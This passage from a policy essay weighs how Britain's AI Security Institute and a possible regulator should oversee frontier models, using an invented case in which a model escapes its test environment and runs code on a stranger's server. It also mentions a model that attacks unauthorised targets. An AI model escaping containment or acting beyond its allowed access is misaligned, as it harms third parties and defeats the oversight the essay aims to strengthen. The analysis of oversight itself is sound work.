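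Coroners in England and Wales have had less success. When a coroner reports a danger that could cause more deaths, the recipient has 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. There is no fine for ignoring the report, and many recipients reply late or not at all. The Chief Coroner has begun to publish a list of those who fail to respond.

A law could give AI developers 30 days to answer each numbered recommendation from AISI, or a few days if a launch was close. If a developer ignored the deadline, a court could order it to reply, much as courts can enforce NTSB subpoenas. AISI would remain advisory-only, because a developer could lawfully answer "no" and release the model the same day.

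Some replies would have to stay confidential, since explaining why a flaw remains unfixed would help attackers. AISI could still publish how many recommendations each developer had accepted, refused or not yet answered. Lawyers would probably write the refusals and keep them vague, partly because a claimant might use a frank one in a negligence case. A standard form could help by asking for a decision, a date and one technical reason.

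AISI would also need to change what it produces. It publishes mainly measurements, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the Trends Report was not intended to make policy recommendations. To use the duty, AISI would have to make recommendations that a developer can accept or refuse, such as "keep this filter on for all customers until you have repeated the test", and some of them would turn out to be wrong.

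GPT-6 Astra would have been a good first case. AISI could have recommended that OpenAI reduce the model's tendency to attack unauthorised targets before release. OpenAI might have replied that its filters already blocked such attacks in the public version. That could be a good reason to refuse, and AISI could have checked it by rerunning the simulations with the filters switched back on.

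## Whether the adviser needs a regulator beside it

Even if the law required developers to respond to AISI's recommendations, a developer could reject them all and still release its model. In 2026 two parliamentary committees and the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a British regulator that could intervene. Others would rather leave AISI as it is, give it more powers, or rely on private evaluators.

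The table compares these options using an invented case. Three weeks before a launch, an engineer discovers that the new model got out of its test environment and ran code on a stranger's server. The server's owner hasn't noticed, there is no obvious damage, and nobody yet knows why the model did it. In this case, any public body with a legal right to reports must receive one within 72 hours. The table leaves out powers that governments hold for other purposes, such as American export controls.

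| Arrangement | Who learns of the escape, and when | Who can stop the release | What the developer has reason to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with voluntary cooperation | Possibly nobody, unless the developer tells the adviser or the model does it again in the adviser's tests | Only the developer | The whole event |
| Adviser with information powers | The adviser, within 72 hours | Only the developer | Anything the law doesn't require it to report |
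| Adviser beside a separate regulator | The adviser, within 72 hours, and the regulator soon afterwards if the danger is serious | The regulator | How serious the escape was |
| Adviser turned into a regulator | The regulator, within 72 hours | The regulator | How serious it was, and any warnings that staff ignored |
| Private evaluators reporting to government | The evaluator, perhaps only at its next assessment, and the government if the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophe | A judge, if the risk is catastrophic | The event until the next assessment, then any sign of imminent danger |

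A regulator is the only outsider in the table who could delay the launch just because nobody understands the escape yet, and it could do so only if the powers Parliament gave it allow this.

### Leaving AISI as it is

The British and American governments have mostly defended voluntary cooperation, and some legislators agree. In a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

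The best argument for this arrangement is its record. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and ten other countries have set up similar organisations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Regulation might also keep useful models out of Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article, cites research which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no general AI law, so much of its figure must have another cause. At most, the four-point difference suggests how many more releases stricter European rules might delay or block, and the two markets differ in other ways too.

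The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access or disclosure, or any action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. Better relations could improve access and disclosure, but would do little about such disagreements. Suppose AISI thinks the escape in the example shows a dangerous tendency, while the developer thinks it resulted from a badly configured test. Both could be sincere, and the developer's view would prevail.

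Ministers reply that other laws already cover AI at the point of use. When an MP called voluntary commitments insufficient, a minister also pointed to new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. This is a fair answer about a chatbot that harms its users, but a poor one about a model that has reached somebody else's server before it has any users.

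### Giving the adviser information powers

Parliament could instead let AISI demand models, records and incident reports, without letting it stop anything. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued for part of this in September. It wants AISI to have a statutory footing and developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee also wants a regulator, but Parliament could enact this proposal without creating one.

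This arrangement is attractive because AISI would no longer need a developer's goodwill, and the developer would still have little to fear from AISI itself. The NTSB has worked this way for half a century. In the invented case, AISI would learn of the escape at least 18 days before launch. It could obtain the logs, rerun the test and find out whether the developer's explanation was right.

But AISI might conclude that the model was dangerous, and the company might launch it anyway. Defenders of this arrangement can reply that others would act on AISI's finding. AISI could publish a warning, large customers could postpone buying the model, and ministers could ask Parliament for an emergency law. These responses would probably be enough if fixing the model took a week and a reckless launch would embarrass the company, but they seem much less reliable if a rival is about to release a better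 model.

Compulsion also changes what people say. An engineer who talks voluntarily may mention an odd result that nobody asked about, while a lawyer responding to a legal demand usually answers only the question. AISI would therefore still want a voluntary channel alongside the compulsory one.

In October 2026 the British government proposed stronger powers in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. These powers are mostly for gathering information, since a test produces evidence but doesn't determine whether a model may go on sale. Smith complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it.

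The clause would apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The model in the invented case has no customers yet. Its developer might be covered by the law because of an older product, but could argue that the power did not extend to an unreleased one.

### A regulator separate from AISI

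In its November report, *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted ministers to decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. Under the plan, as the Society for Computers and Law describes it, AISI would supply technical evidence and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already in use.

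The power to pause testing may be the most useful of these in the hypothetical case, because the model escaped during a test and the next test could go worse even if the company postponed the launch.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar proposal on 13 July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the regulator the institute proposed could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. Part of the institute's complaint was that AISI's technical work, though excellent, had too little connection to anyone who could act on it.

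The Joint Committee on Human Rights would give its regulator a much wider job. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. The regulator would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, forbid launches and order products off the market. It would also keep a public repository of incidents, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The repository would help people find out which systems cause harm, but the developer in the invented case would be more willing to describe the escape privately.

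Under that plan, two public bodies could test the same model. This might work if AISI tested whether the model helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, while the regulator tested it for discrimination. If both tested for everything, developers would spend much of their time preparing the same model twice.

The main argument for separating the adviser from the regulator is that it leaves AISI free to admit uncertainty. An official who has to justify blocking a product has a reason to make the evidence sound firmer than it is, and one who has just approved it has a reason to play down a later warning. AISI could report that it had seen one escape, did not know the cause and thought another was fairly likely. The regulator would then decide whether that justified a delay, and would take the blame if it chose badly.

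Britain may not have enough experts or money for both bodies. At least 13 British regulators already had AI-related responsibilities in February 2026. They told the human rights committee that new statutory powers alone would not be enough. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that better funding and closer cooperation were more pressing. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

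The regulator could stay small if it covered only frontier developers and relied on AISI for technical work. That answers much of the objection about cost, but it creates another problem because AISI's findings would become the evidence for decisions against the companies that cooperate with AISI.

Ministers have not accepted the case for a separate regulator. In August, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, kept regulation as a fallback but said the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, so its formal reply to the November report is due in January 2027.

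### Turning AISI into the regulator

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) have suggested AISI as the regulator to enforce it. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of such systems and create powers to monitor and control the work leading up to them. More than 70 MPs and peers had backed a ban by September, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. A private member's bill with the same name has gone before Parliament, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

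In a merged body, the people who understood the logs could stop the launch that afternoon without having to persuade a second organisation. Britain would also need only one team of scarce specialists. Someone who thinks the next escape could be irreversible may care more about saving two days than about hearing of every near miss, but the near misses matter more to someone who expects many small failures before any large one.

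The EU's AI Office is the closest working example, although it was meant from the start to enforce the law rather than only advise. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can use independent experts to evaluate a model, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine a developer or require it to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall a model.

The AI Office used its information powers almost at once. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that on 24 August the Office sent leading developers formal requests for details of their security practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins about a month earlier.

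These requests are good evidence that a body with both kinds of power can begin by asking questions, but weaker evidence that it will get candid answers. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer, but the company can answer truthfully without volunteering an awkward fact that nobody asked about. RUSI also observes that developers hesitate to give the AI Office their models, which suggests that the Office's power to punish discourages some cooperation.

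In the invented case, the AI Office might learn of the escape late, because the Act's reporting duty might not cover a harmless escape during testing. A developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by launch, or shortly afterwards if it used the permitted delay. If the AI Office first learned of the escape from that report, most or all of the three weeks would have passed. It could then restrict the model, but only once it knew what to look for.

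The EU has also kept some independent advice beside its regulator, the AI Office. A panel of scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. A British version of the merger could include a similar arrangement, though AISI's best people could not easily be both the regulator's staff and its independent critics.

### Private evaluators and two American bills

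In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes independent evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

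The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, also relies on private evaluators but gives the government more control over them. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the evaluators and receive reports.

| | Anthropic's draft, as reported | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status of evaluators | Registered with Commerce | Licensed by Commerce, which can revoke the licence |
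| When they must warn Commerce of imminent danger | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment | Within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion |
| Size of harm that justifies stopping a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who stops the model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act is therefore closer to a regulator with private inspectors than to a purely private scheme. The Secretary's order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days before a final order replaced it, two and a half times as long as the 18 days for which Commerce's directive kept Fable offline in June. The developer could ask the department for a hearing but could not go to court before the final order, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade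 a judge first, which protects a company better from a mistaken order but could delay action in an emergency.

Either bill would limit a repeat of June. The FRONTIER Act would bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A department could still try to restrict a model on another ground, such as ordinary export policy.

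Private evaluation is attractive because companies have already accepted it. Anthropic gave METR much closer access to its internal work than AISI's published terms provide. Private evaluators can also pay higher salaries than a ministry could, and several competing firms might develop better tests than one public body.

The obvious objection is that the developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings. Banning payment by result doesn't remove the problem, because an evaluator with a reputation for harsh findings may not get the next contract. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by allowing an evaluator to lose its licence if the models it verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and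 the developer had failed to fix it. The bill would also make the evaluator immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be its main incentive to be rigorous.

The lack of settled methods is a more basic difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an OpenAI plan for relying on audits and evaluations whose methods did not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would make evaluators submit their methods to Commerce for approval. But Commerce would need people able to judge those methods, so private evaluators would not remove the need for a technical body like CAISI.

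Anthropic's threshold is a serious problem in the invented case, because one unexplained visit to a stranger's server falls far short of $1 billion in damage. As reported, the evaluator's duty to warn Commerce would therefore not apply, even if an assessment took place in those three weeks. In the policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) also wanted developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis, so the government might hear about the escape that way, but it still could not stop the launch.

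Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report "loss of control" of a model to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The bill does not define the phrase, so the developer could argue that it never lost control, since it could have switched the model off at any time. The Under Secretary would keep any report from the public but share it with any state attorney general who opted in to receive it. Company lawyers worry about these officials because they could sue over a late report, and perhaps over the incident itself under their states' ordinary laws.

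Both bills would also override some state laws on frontier AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft also seems narrower than the company's June framework. Quartz (2026) listed four dangers in that framework, including AI that speeds up AI development, while the reported draft covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control.

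Neither bill looked likely to pass soon. In September, Semafor described a third proposal, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only one with a real chance of passing before 2027.

### Would a nearby regulator silence companies?

The usual argument against a separate regulator is that companies would stop confiding in AISI if a regulator beside it could punish them. The argument's five premises are only partly true, and British practice gives some reason to doubt its conclusion. The ICO can fine companies for poor security, yet companies still ask the NCSC for help after an attack. The ICO also told Reuters in August that it was monitoring the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins and regularly spoke to both companies as their supervisor. AISI therefore already has a regulator beside it, though one concerned only with personal data.

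Developers have also asked for regulation. In September OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements, independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. It would be somewhat inconsistent for either company to say that such a law would make it stop talking to AISI. But a company can sincerely want rules for the whole industry and still hide its own worst failures, and large developers can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals.

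The claim seems right about a regulator that gets its evidence from the adviser's private conversations, and mostly wrong about one that doesn't. An information barrier should therefore depend on how AISI obtained each piece of information:

- AISI could give the regulator the results of its own tests, because the developer knew that AISI was testing the model and could not have kept those results to itself.
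- AISI would keep what a developer or its staff volunteered about a near miss, except when there was a serious and continuing danger. One of the legal protections already used for health or cyber investigations could enforce this.
- Developers would send compulsory reports of serious harm directly to the regulator, so AISI would not have to inform on anyone.

In the invented case, the developer would tell AISI in confidence about the escape, and AISI would recreate the test on its own secure network. If the model escaped again, the regulator would receive AISI's result, but not the engineer's account or the company's internal messages, and could delay the launch.

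The developer would notice that its report had led to the test. Parliament could reassure it by letting the regulator use the result to prevent harm but not to punish the developer for the original escape. The developer also needs a reason to prefer an early delay to the risk of a later one. Suppose reporting leads to a two-week delay, while staying silent carries a one-in-five chance that the regulator finds out later and suspends the model for 12 weeks. Silence then leads to an average delay of 2.4 weeks, so reporting is slightly better for the developer. If the later suspension lasted only eight weeks, the average would be 1.6 weeks and silence would be better.

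A barrier between the adviser and the regulator can also be too strong. Suppose there are 20 dangerous escapes in a year. A merged regulator learns of 10 of them and stops all 10. A separate adviser, which companies trust more, learns of 16. If it warns the regulator of 12, the separate arrangement prevents more harm. If the barrier lets it pass on only eight, the merged regulator does better, although the adviser can still use all 16 to warn other developers. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI, but a barrier with no exception for danger would lose most of the benefit of having a regulator.

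### What aviation separates

Countries have long kept aviation accident investigation separate from regulation. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Under international rules, an investigation should aim to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, and investigators must be independent of the regulator, which may have approved a bad design.

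The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an adviser and a regulator complement each other. After a second crash in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, on incomplete evidence. Investigators took much longer. That September the NTSB recommended that the FAA re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. The FAA had relied on those assumptions when it approved the aircraft, so it was badly placed to investigate them impartially.

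The case is also a reason not to expect too much from a regulator. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA had the information and the power to ground the aircraft, but it warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash killed 157 people.

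The comparison with aviation fails for AI, first because an AI incident can stay secret. A plane crash leaves wreckage and becomes public knowledge. In the invented case only the developer knows about the escape, so an AI investigator cannot begin until someone confides in it. Aviation also has detailed design standards against which an investigator can compare a failed part. AI has few settled standards like these, and investigators may disagree about whether a model's behaviour was a fault.

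The comparison also gives only limited support to a separate AISI. Most of AISI's work is testing models before release. In aviation, the regulator judges a new design before it carries passengers, though the manufacturer does much of the testing. The aviation precedent therefore supports separating incident investigation from regulation, but it gives no particular reason to separate pre-release testing from regulation. In AI, the case for separating testing rests on developers' willingness to share unreleased models. Aviation regulators don't depend on such willingness, because an aircraft cannot legally enter service without their approval.

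Aviation's reason for having independent investigators also applies to AISI. Suppose AISI tests the model in the invented case and finds nothing wrong, but the model escapes again after launch. Investigators would have to ask whether AISI's tests were good enough. Someone outside AISI should lead that inquiry, as with accidents during AISI's own tests, even if AISI never had the power to approve the model.
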